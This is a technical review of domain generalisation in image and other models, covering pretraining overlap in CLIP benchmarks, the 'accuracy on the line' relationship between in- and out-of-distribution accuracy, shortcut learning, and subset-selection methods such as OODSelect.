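| Method | Old: ResNet-50, supervised | New: ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | New: ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
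| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |

SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of the training run, ranks first throughout. Fishr and SagNet, which are designed to favour patterns that hold across all training domains, beat ERM under the old protocol but not under the new one. RSC, which masks the network's strongest features during training, goes from 0.6 points below ERM to 2.2 above it with MoCo-v2. The ranks in the last column mean less, because second and seventh place are only 0.4 points apart.

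The new protocol also halved the number of hyperparameter trials and changed the test domains on two datasets, so pretraining may not explain every change in rank. To support the use of self-supervised weights, Yu and colleagues report that these weights produce method rankings closer to those from training from scratch. The rank correlation is 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3, against 0.26 for supervised pretraining. With only ten methods, however, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

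*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to test a new method on five DomainBed datasets.

### Retraining CLIP without the drawings

A more direct test is to remove the familiar images from the pretraining data and retrain the network. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) began by removing near-duplicates of the test images. They used a version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar. The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

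CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of ImageNet's classes, fell from 50.2% to 44.8% when 8.3 million near-duplicates of the test images were removed from its training data. On ImageNet-R, which also includes paintings, sculptures and other depictions, removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained network as accurate as CLIP on ordinary photos would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches, so near-duplicates explain little of CLIP's advantage.

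But deleting the sketches that most resemble test images leaves many other sketches in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish copies of test images from what they call domain contamination, meaning other images in the same style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures), and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the full collection of 200 million. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet, so the PACS sketches are a fairly new domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. Even after the pruning in the 2023 study, at least 11 million renditions remained.

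The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong type from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
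| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The model trained without renditions scored 22 points lower on them, a loss of more than half, but no lower on natural images. The ratio between the two models' scores on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the filter's target precision was 98%, which could have left about a million non-natural images in the training set.

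The two studies use different test sets and amounts of data, so one can't simply subtract one loss from the other. Still, the comparison strongly suggests that removing copies of test images is not enough to make a domain new to the model.

### Later data and reworded data

The same problem arises with time series, such as hourly temperatures or daily page views. A model can't have trained on data collected after its release, but that data may still come from a domain covered in pretraining. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared six pretrained forecasting models with seven other methods on data from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model. The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. Their largest advantage was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best one had a 28% lower error than the best classical method.

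Older Wikipedia page views make up most of the pretraining data for the TimesFM model family. TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places above them on other series. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that testing on later data rules out memorised answers but not familiarity with the domain. Both families forecast the same series, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result, but TimesFM's design may happen to suit the sudden bursts in Wikipedia traffic.

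Training on reworded test questions can raise a language model's benchmark score. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored near chance there, so that comparison is weak. On two programming benchmarks, no single standard filter for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of the equivalent problems the researchers had found in a public training corpus.

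Pretraining on data from the held-out domain does not always improve performance on it. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) pretrained models for tabular data on one dataset at a time and found that transfer was no better when the pretraining and test datasets came from the same domain. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much overlap matters for each kind of model.

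### DomainBed-OOP

Retraining CLIP is expensive, and many developers don't publish their pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues therefore look for familiarity in the pretrained network itself. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it trains them so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. For an image I and a text T such as "a photo of a dog", the alignment score is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

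f_I(I) · f_T(T) / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖)

Teterwak and colleagues calculated this score for every image in five DomainBed datasets, using the correct label and the network before fine-tuning. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.40, which often had the class name written in them. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored 0.21 or higher and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored lower, and the out-of-pretraining images make up DomainBed-OOP.

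They fine-tuned each method on complete training domains and used the split only for testing. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. The last row is for a model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain.

| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 30.9 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 24.8 |
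| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 24.1 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
| SAGM | 73.2 | 46.9 | 26.3 |
| Attention tuning | 78.4 | 51.8 | 26.6 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Model parameter averaging (MPA) | 79.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6 | 53.7 | 27.9 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 29.3 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 83.6 | 55.3 | 28.3 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 26.9 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| Trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 15.2 |

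Every method does much worse on the second group. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely mostly on pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. CLIPood and MIRO, for example, keep the fine-tuned network close to the original CLIP.

Their own figures don't fully support this. CLIPood beats the original CLIP by 5.7 points on in-pretraining images and by 9.0 on the others, so it must have learned something useful from the training domains. Fine-tuning helped more where pretraining had left room for improvement, and the PACS results show the same pattern image by image. Among 8,621 in-pretraining images, fine-tuning with CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones. Among 1,065 out-of-pretraining images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

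### What a low alignment score means

The score measures how well CLIP already matches an image with its correct label, which is also how CLIP classifies images. A low score may mean that the style was missing from pretraining, but it can also mean that the image is hard or the label is wrong. So although the names of the two groups suggest that only one group resembles CLIP's pretraining data, the score does not measure that resemblance.

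The last row of the table helps separate these explanations. The model trained on all domains has seen the test domain but still loses 15.2 points between the two groups. CLIPood loses 27.6, so more than half of its drop would remain even with training data from the test domain. Much of the rest comes from Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset. On the other four datasets, CLIPood loses 23.6 points on average and the model trained on all domains loses 16.4. This calculation may overstate how hard the images are in themselves, because both models started from CLIP and would share its weaknesses.

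Teterwak and colleagues checked samples of images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, which covers most of the out-of-pretraining range. They judged 23% of the labels wrong in Terra Incognita, 12% in Office-Home, 11% in DomainNet, 3% in VLCS and none in PACS. Outside Terra Incognita, images with low scores also tend to show smaller objects, such as a car in front of a historic building. The mix of classes also differs. Most of the out-of-pretraining images in PACS and VLCS show people, perhaps because web captions seldom describe someone as "a person".

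Teterwak and colleagues also split the images by their similarity to the closest LAION image, which is a more direct measure of overlap. With this split, accuracy on the two groups differed by only about 6 points on average, and on VLCS it was slightly higher for the less similar images. DomainBed-OOP is therefore a useful collection of images that CLIP handles badly, but a low score on it doesn't show that a method fails on domains missing from pretraining.

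### A harder test for CLIP

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for CLIP because the domains within each one are so alike. They instead fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 other datasets, most of which have different classes. They score each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging one measure based on the images and another based on the class names.

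The further a dataset is from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helps (correlation −0.76). On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tunes the whole network does worse than the original CLIP. However, the class names account for most of this relationship. The correlation is −0.61 when distance is measured from class names alone and only −0.10 when it is measured from images alone. The test therefore seems to measure transfer to new classes more than to new kinds of image.

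Son and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain CLIP, so they also tried to make it forget a set of domains. They trained it to represent DomainNet images internally the same way as random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images. They trained a control network only on the captioned images.

| Test data | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
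| DomainNet, real photos | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Compared with the control, accuracy fell by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, so the network had become worse at DomainNet without forgetting sketches in general. It also lost 4.2 points on the 33 datasets, which did not include DomainNet. Unlearning of this kind is a poor substitute for removing a style before training, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did.

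### The case for broad pretraining

One reply is that broad pretraining is a good way to make a model robust. Someone who wants to recognise sketches should use a network trained on sketches. Breadth may also help with styles the network has not encountered, which would be generalisation in the full sense.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested the second claim in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by applying leave-one-domain-out evaluation to CLIP's own training. They trained small CLIP models on datasets of similar size but with different mixtures of styles, and tested them on the same sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on natural images, 30.1% when they added clip art, paintings and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when they also included sketches of the tested classes. Adding the other styles therefore gave a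 bit over 40% of the full mixture's improvement. It did not help with DomainNet's quick line drawings, which had too few features in common with the other styles.

Partial coverage of a domain could even hurt. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports this explanation.

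*LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) tests large pretrained models on images that are unlikely to resemble anything on the web. Earlier robustness tests used distortions such as blur and noise, which are common in LAION. *LAION-C* instead uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. One large network pretrained on LAION scored 99.8% on clean images in 16 classes but averaged 57% over the six distortions. Training it on the distortions raised that average to 88%. Most of the loss therefore came from the distortions being unfamiliar, although some came from the damage they do to the image.

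The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions, though people still did better on the strongest vertical-line distortion. Broad pretraining evidently gives some robustness to new kinds of image, even though models perform much worse on them than on familiar ones.

### Two different questions

Whether overlap with pretraining is a flaw depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Yu and colleagues advise using the strongest pretrained weights available to get the best performance on a new domain. For comparing methods that learn from the training domains, they advise using weights that contain as little information about the test domain as possible.

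The first question is whether a particular system will work in a particular place. If its users will submit sketches like those on the web, a high score on PACS sketches is evidence that it will work for them, whichever stage of training produced the score. The test should still exclude copies of pretraining images, and its images should resemble the pretraining data about as closely as the images the system will receive in use. A hospital whose slides have never been online can't infer from CLIP's small gap on sketches that its own gap will be small.

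To answer the second question, whether a method can generalise beyond its data, a researcher must know what those data were. A researcher comparing fine-tuning methods should start them all from the same network and report that network's score before fine-tuning. Comparing the scores before and after would have shown at once that ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on PACS. To claim that a model generalises to a new style, the researcher also has to keep that style out of pretraining. Training from scratch does this, but most benchmarks are too small for it. Teterwak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 28.0% on the five datasets, while a larger CLIP network trained with the same method averaged 73.6%.

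Camera-trap photographs are a useful test for both questions, because web pretraining seems to cover them less well. On Terra Incognita, CLIP without fine-tuning has an accuracy of 33.2%. CLIPood raises this to 58.5% at locations it was not trained on, but a model trained on all the locations reaches 92.4%.

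## How in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy, and what the average conceals

A developer whose data all come from one source can measure ID accuracy but not OOD accuracy. ID accuracy would still be enough to choose between models if the model that did better on familiar data reliably did better elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it does, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern image networks.

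For each pair of distributions, *Accuracy on the Line* trained many models on the first, varying the architecture, amount of training data, training algorithm and random seed. It tested every model on fresh data from both distributions and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, with one point per model. For many pairs, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern now named after the paper's title.

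The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for once both axes are rescaled. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected again in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
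| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In most of these cases, a model's ID accuracy alone closely predicted its OOD accuracy, even though OOD accuracy was often much lower. On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data only moved models along the line.

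A high R² is less useful than it looks for choosing between two good models, because R² rises with the spread of the models' scores. If the OOD scores of a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 1 on the rescaled axis, and the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.07, R² is 1 − 0.07², or about 0.995. Among similar models whose OOD scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same scatter gives an R² of about 0.51.

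### The probit scale and effective robustness

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relationship between two accuracies usually bends near the top. Miller and colleagues straightened it with the probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probit Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The line is then

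Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

This example uses an invented slope of a = 0.8 and intercept of b = −0.3. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.2816. The line gives 0.8 · 1.2816 − 0.3 = 0.725, so the predicted OOD accuracy is Φ(0.725), or 76.6%. The table repeats this calculation for other models on the same line.

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD error divided by ID error |
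|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.1% | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 54.8% | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 64.6% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 76.6% | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 84.5% | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.9 | 5.9 |

As in-distribution accuracy rises, the gap first grows and then shrinks, while the error ratio rises throughout. A team that raised its model's in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 99% could report that the gap had fallen by almost two thirds, although the model had only moved along the line that every other model follows.

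Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that allows for this. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

OOD accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b)

The line is fitted to models trained only on the ID data. Relative to the invented line, a model with 90% ID and 80% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 3.4 points, and one with 95% and 84% has −0.5 points. The second model is still the better choice for the new domain, since it gets more inputs right there. Researchers use effective robustness to tell whether a training method improved OOD accuracy by more than the gain expected from higher ID accuracy.

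Pretraining does not always help by this measure. On the satellite images and on CIFAR-10.2, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on both distributions but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the camera-trap photographs they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. They also cite concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness.

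One experiment by Miller and colleagues helps show whether new test data are harder or merely unfamiliar. They took networks trained on ImageNet, which also contains the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and ran them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on either. These networks still scored lower on CIFAR-10.2, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual gap therefore seems to come from harder pictures and part from training on CIFAR-10. The pictures may be harder only for current networks, since people do about equally well on both sets.

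### Why the points might form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. An input x has d coordinates, its mean is μ·y, and each coordinate varies around that mean with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so the probit of its accuracy is simply

θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

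This is a signal-to-noise ratio. In the new domain, the mean changes from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation changes from σ to γσ. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. In the second, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ measures how closely the random direction Δ aligns with the classifier's weights θ. When the number of coordinates d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the alignment is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 coordinates that is about 0.003, so every classifier is close to the line.

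The theory requires the direction of the change to be independent of the model, and a shortcut violates this requirement. If a model has learned to use stain colour, and colour relates to disease differently at the new hospital, the change is along a direction the model relies on. Miller and colleagues similarly note that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can become highly non-linear if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models.

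The theory also predicts that the linear relationship should break down when the new domain changes the correlations between input coordinates. One of the exceptions fits this prediction. Adding independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, but adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as ordinary CIFAR-10 images raised R² to 0.93.

Camelyon17, the Dutch tumour benchmark, is the most striking exception. Among models with an ID accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the unseen hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%, so ID accuracy would have given a developer almost no help in choosing a model for a new hospital. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it considerably.

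### What the line seems to say about shortcuts

When a shortcut works in the training domains but misleads in the new one, relying on it more raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy. Models that differ mainly in this reliance therefore form a downward-sloping line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. For example, the hypothetical stain model is more accurate than the tissue model in-distribution but far less accurate at the new hospital.

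On many benchmarks, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so many researchers inferred that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. In a large 2022 study of fine-tuned image networks, Wenzel and colleagues found several patterns in plots of OOD against ID accuracy, including vertical and horizontal bands of points, but none in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They advised practitioners who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on ID accuracy.

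Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They returned to the Dutch tumour images with ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

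They then repeated the retraining with a method that pushes models to differ. It trains 24 last layers at once and adds a penalty when two of them respond to the same features. For an image with features h, the penalty for layers g_i and g_j is the dot product of their gradients,

∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

which is large when the same small change in the features would affect both predictions in the same way. A layer can lower its penalty by using features that the other 23 neglect.

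In nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary models whose last layer was trained for longer had higher ID accuracy but lower accuracy at the unseen hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were tiny, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern was clearer among the deliberately varied models, which covered a wider range. In several networks, both accuracies rose together up to a point, beyond which models with higher ID accuracy did worse at the unseen hospital.

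When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines were replaced by a vertical band, the same pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The ten networks differ so much in accuracy at the unseen hospital that pooling them hides the trend within each.

They also tested five other datasets with ordinary training and some common variants, and found falling patterns to some degree in four:

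| Data | What differs in the test | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers, 172 subjects | Time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, birds pasted onto land or water | Background association reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Score on the worst group | Trade-off when fine-tuning, almost none when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits | Time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
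| Hospital readmissions | Time period | Mostly rising |

The Waterbirds result is unsurprising because the dataset was deliberately designed to reverse the association. The paper abstracts are better evidence, since nobody designed the change in them. It is still hard to say how common falling lines are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. Miller and colleagues had also varied training time on several datasets and found that the models stayed on a rising line.

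If OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, training-domain validation would systematically discard the models that do best elsewhere, because it favours high ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise studies that select models this way and then report no trade-off, since the selected models cover only a narrow range of ID accuracy. This objection is fair for only part of the DomainBed comparison, because the specialised methods also gained no clear lead over ERM under oracle selection. However, oracle selection limited to final checkpoints would have missed any model that was more robust halfway through training.

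Methods that build in knowledge of the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments, so the data alone don't force the trade-off seen on the tumour images. A falling line between ID and OOD accuracy describes models trained in certain ways, and models trained differently may do better on both.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. They also prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

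A linear model shows roughly how this could happen. It can fit a wrongly labelled training example by giving small weights to nuisance features that set the example apart. These features vary little in fresh ID data, so the weights do hardly any harm there. But if each of 1,000 nuisance features shifts slightly in a new domain, the effects on the score can add up and change the predicted label. When the settings that raise ID accuracy also let a model memorise more, the most accurate models in-distribution can become the least accurate in other domains. Sanyal and colleagues add that shortcuts make this more likely, because a model that relies on an easy shortcut treats much of the real but more complex signal as a nuisance.

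### Whether the benchmarks shift the shortcut enough

Even where the line does rise, the models may depend on shortcuts. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. If a second hospital's X-rays also come largely from treated patients, the tube predicts the label there too, so holding out that hospital would not reveal the problem. The model would fail on patients who have not yet been diagnosed, who are the ones who need it.

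Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many standard benchmarks have this defect. They call a benchmark misspecified if its new domain does not change the shortcuts enough for relying on them to reduce accuracy. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) require the shortcut to reverse in the new domain or its signal to become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

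The idea can be written with two models. Let f_core use only features whose relation to the label is stable, and let f_all use those features and the shortcut. If P is the training distribution and Q the new one, a test that exposes reliance on the shortcut needs both

acc_P(f_all) > acc_P(f_core) and acc_Q(f_all) < acc_Q(f_core)

The stain example shows how a real change can fall short of this. A model that relies only on stain has 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, and the tissue model has 85% accuracy everywhere. Suppose that at a new hospital the stain still matches the label on 90% of slides. The shortcut is weaker there, but the stain model is still more accurate than the tissue model, at 90% to 85%, so the two models lie on a rising line. The tissue model is more accurate only when the stain matches on fewer than 85% of slides.

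Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a similar experiment with numerical predictions. They generated the target as

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

where x is a stable feature, r stands for the other features and s controls how those relate to the target. They trained with s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, a model using all features beat one using only x. With s = −1, the order reversed.

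Intermediate values of s show how much the shortcut must change before using it raises the test error. Suppose there is one feature r, that x and r are independent, and that r and the noise each have variance 1. The model with all features predicts a contribution of b·r, but the actual contribution is s·b·r, so its average squared error is 1 + b²(1 − s)². The model with only x omits this contribution, so its error is 1 + b²s². The two errors are equal at s = 1/2. With b = 1 and s = 0.6, the shortcut has lost 40% of its strength, but the model that uses it still has the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.36. At s = −1, its error is 5, compared with 2 for the model with only x.

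Machlanski and colleagues used their experiment to explain a 2024 result by Nastl and Hardt, who found that models restricted to causal features did worse on new domains than models given every feature. In the three tabular datasets with the largest differences, many of the supposedly causal features had changed their relation to the label the most, while many of the other features had barely changed theirs. Using all the features worked better on those data, but would have worked worse if the other features' relation to the label had reversed.

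Salaudeen and colleagues show that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. They then checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Stanford HAI reports that many commonly used image datasets fail because they show this correlation, known as accuracy on the line, while the online comments dataset contains the kind of shortcuts a test needs. Colored MNIST meets the requirement by design when the held-out domain is the one with the reversed colour rule. PACS and Terra Incognita fail it because their correlations are 0.81 and 0.89 over all the images of a held-out domain.

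A clear line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy is evidence that a benchmark is poor at exposing shortcuts, but a missing line does not prove that it is good at exposing them. On CIFAR-10, for example, random pixel noise weakened the line without reversing any known shortcut. Camelyon17 has no clear line, and that may be due to shortcuts, to the small number of slides or to both.

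A benchmark that fails can still be useful. If the associations at the old camera locations also hold at new ones, a model that uses them will do better there, and its high score accurately predicts its performance. The failure matters when researchers use the benchmark to judge methods designed to remove shortcuts. On such data, removing a shortcut throws away useful information, so a tie with ERM may be weak evidence about whether the method works. This is another possible reason for the near-ties in DomainBed.

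The same problem occurs with text. Štefánik and colleagues found in 2025 that question-answering datasets used as OOD tests can share shortcuts with the training data. For instance, a model might pick whichever phrase is closest to words from the question. If that shortcut works on both datasets, the model loses little accuracy on the second, and the small gap doesn't show how accurate the model would be where the shortcut fails.

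### Looking inside the held-out domain

A rising line for a whole domain can also hide a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Choose the training domains and the held-out domain, following the benchmark's usual split.
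2. Train a large and varied set of models on the training domains, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
3. Measure each model's ID accuracy and apply the probit transform.
4. Record for every model and every held-out example whether the model labelled it correctly.
5. Fix a number S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy.
6. Measure the correlation on those examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

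Trying every possible subset in the fifth step would take far too long. The method instead gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. By the end, most weights are near 0 or 1, which separates the chosen examples from the rest.

In Terra Incognita, the held-out domain is one camera location. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.89 across all its photographs, but −0.77 on the 1,000 (about 16%) that OODSelect chose. The photographs it did not choose tend to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. Those it chose include infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats.

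The chest X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The models trained on four public collections, with a fifth held out. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Held-out data | Examples | Largest such subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
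| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour patches, hospital H5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tumour patches, hospital H4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

PACS is the exception, because only about 6% of its sketches form such a subset, and by 60% the correlation is roughly zero. The rising line describes most of the sketch domain fairly well.

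It may seem impossible for 77% of the X-rays to have a correlation of −0.60 when the whole set has one of 0.86. But the overall accuracy is a weighted average,

0.77 · (accuracy on the chosen images) + 0.23 · (accuracy on the rest)

A model that is 2 points less accurate than another on the chosen images will still be more accurate overall if it is more than 6.7 points better on the rest. A small group of images on which models differ a lot can therefore determine the direction of the whole line.

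The correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy on the 55,000 images falls as ID accuracy rises, but not how far it falls. A hospital may not care if the model with the best ID accuracy loses half a point on those images, but it would want a different model if the loss were ten points. To judge the harm, one also needs the slope of the line and the accuracies themselves.

### Would a search always find such a subset?

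An obvious objection is that a search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation will find one by chance. Stronger models will happen to misclassify some images that weaker models get right, and selecting those images is enough to produce the correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones of the same sizes. The random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the correlation. This control does not answer the objection, however, because it did not involve searching for subsets.

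Using separate models for testing addresses much of this concern. If an image had entered the subset only because of accidental errors by the models in the search, new models would be unlikely to repeat those errors, and the correlation would have moved back towards its usual positive value, but it stayed negative. Models of the same design could still share quirks, so Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some families of networks and tested on others. For chest X-rays, the correlation became weaker but the conclusion held. Rank correlations, which a few unusual models can't distort much, gave similar results.

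Subsets of neighbouring sizes also overlapped more than random selections would, even though the search ran separately for each size and did not require smaller subsets to lie inside larger ones.

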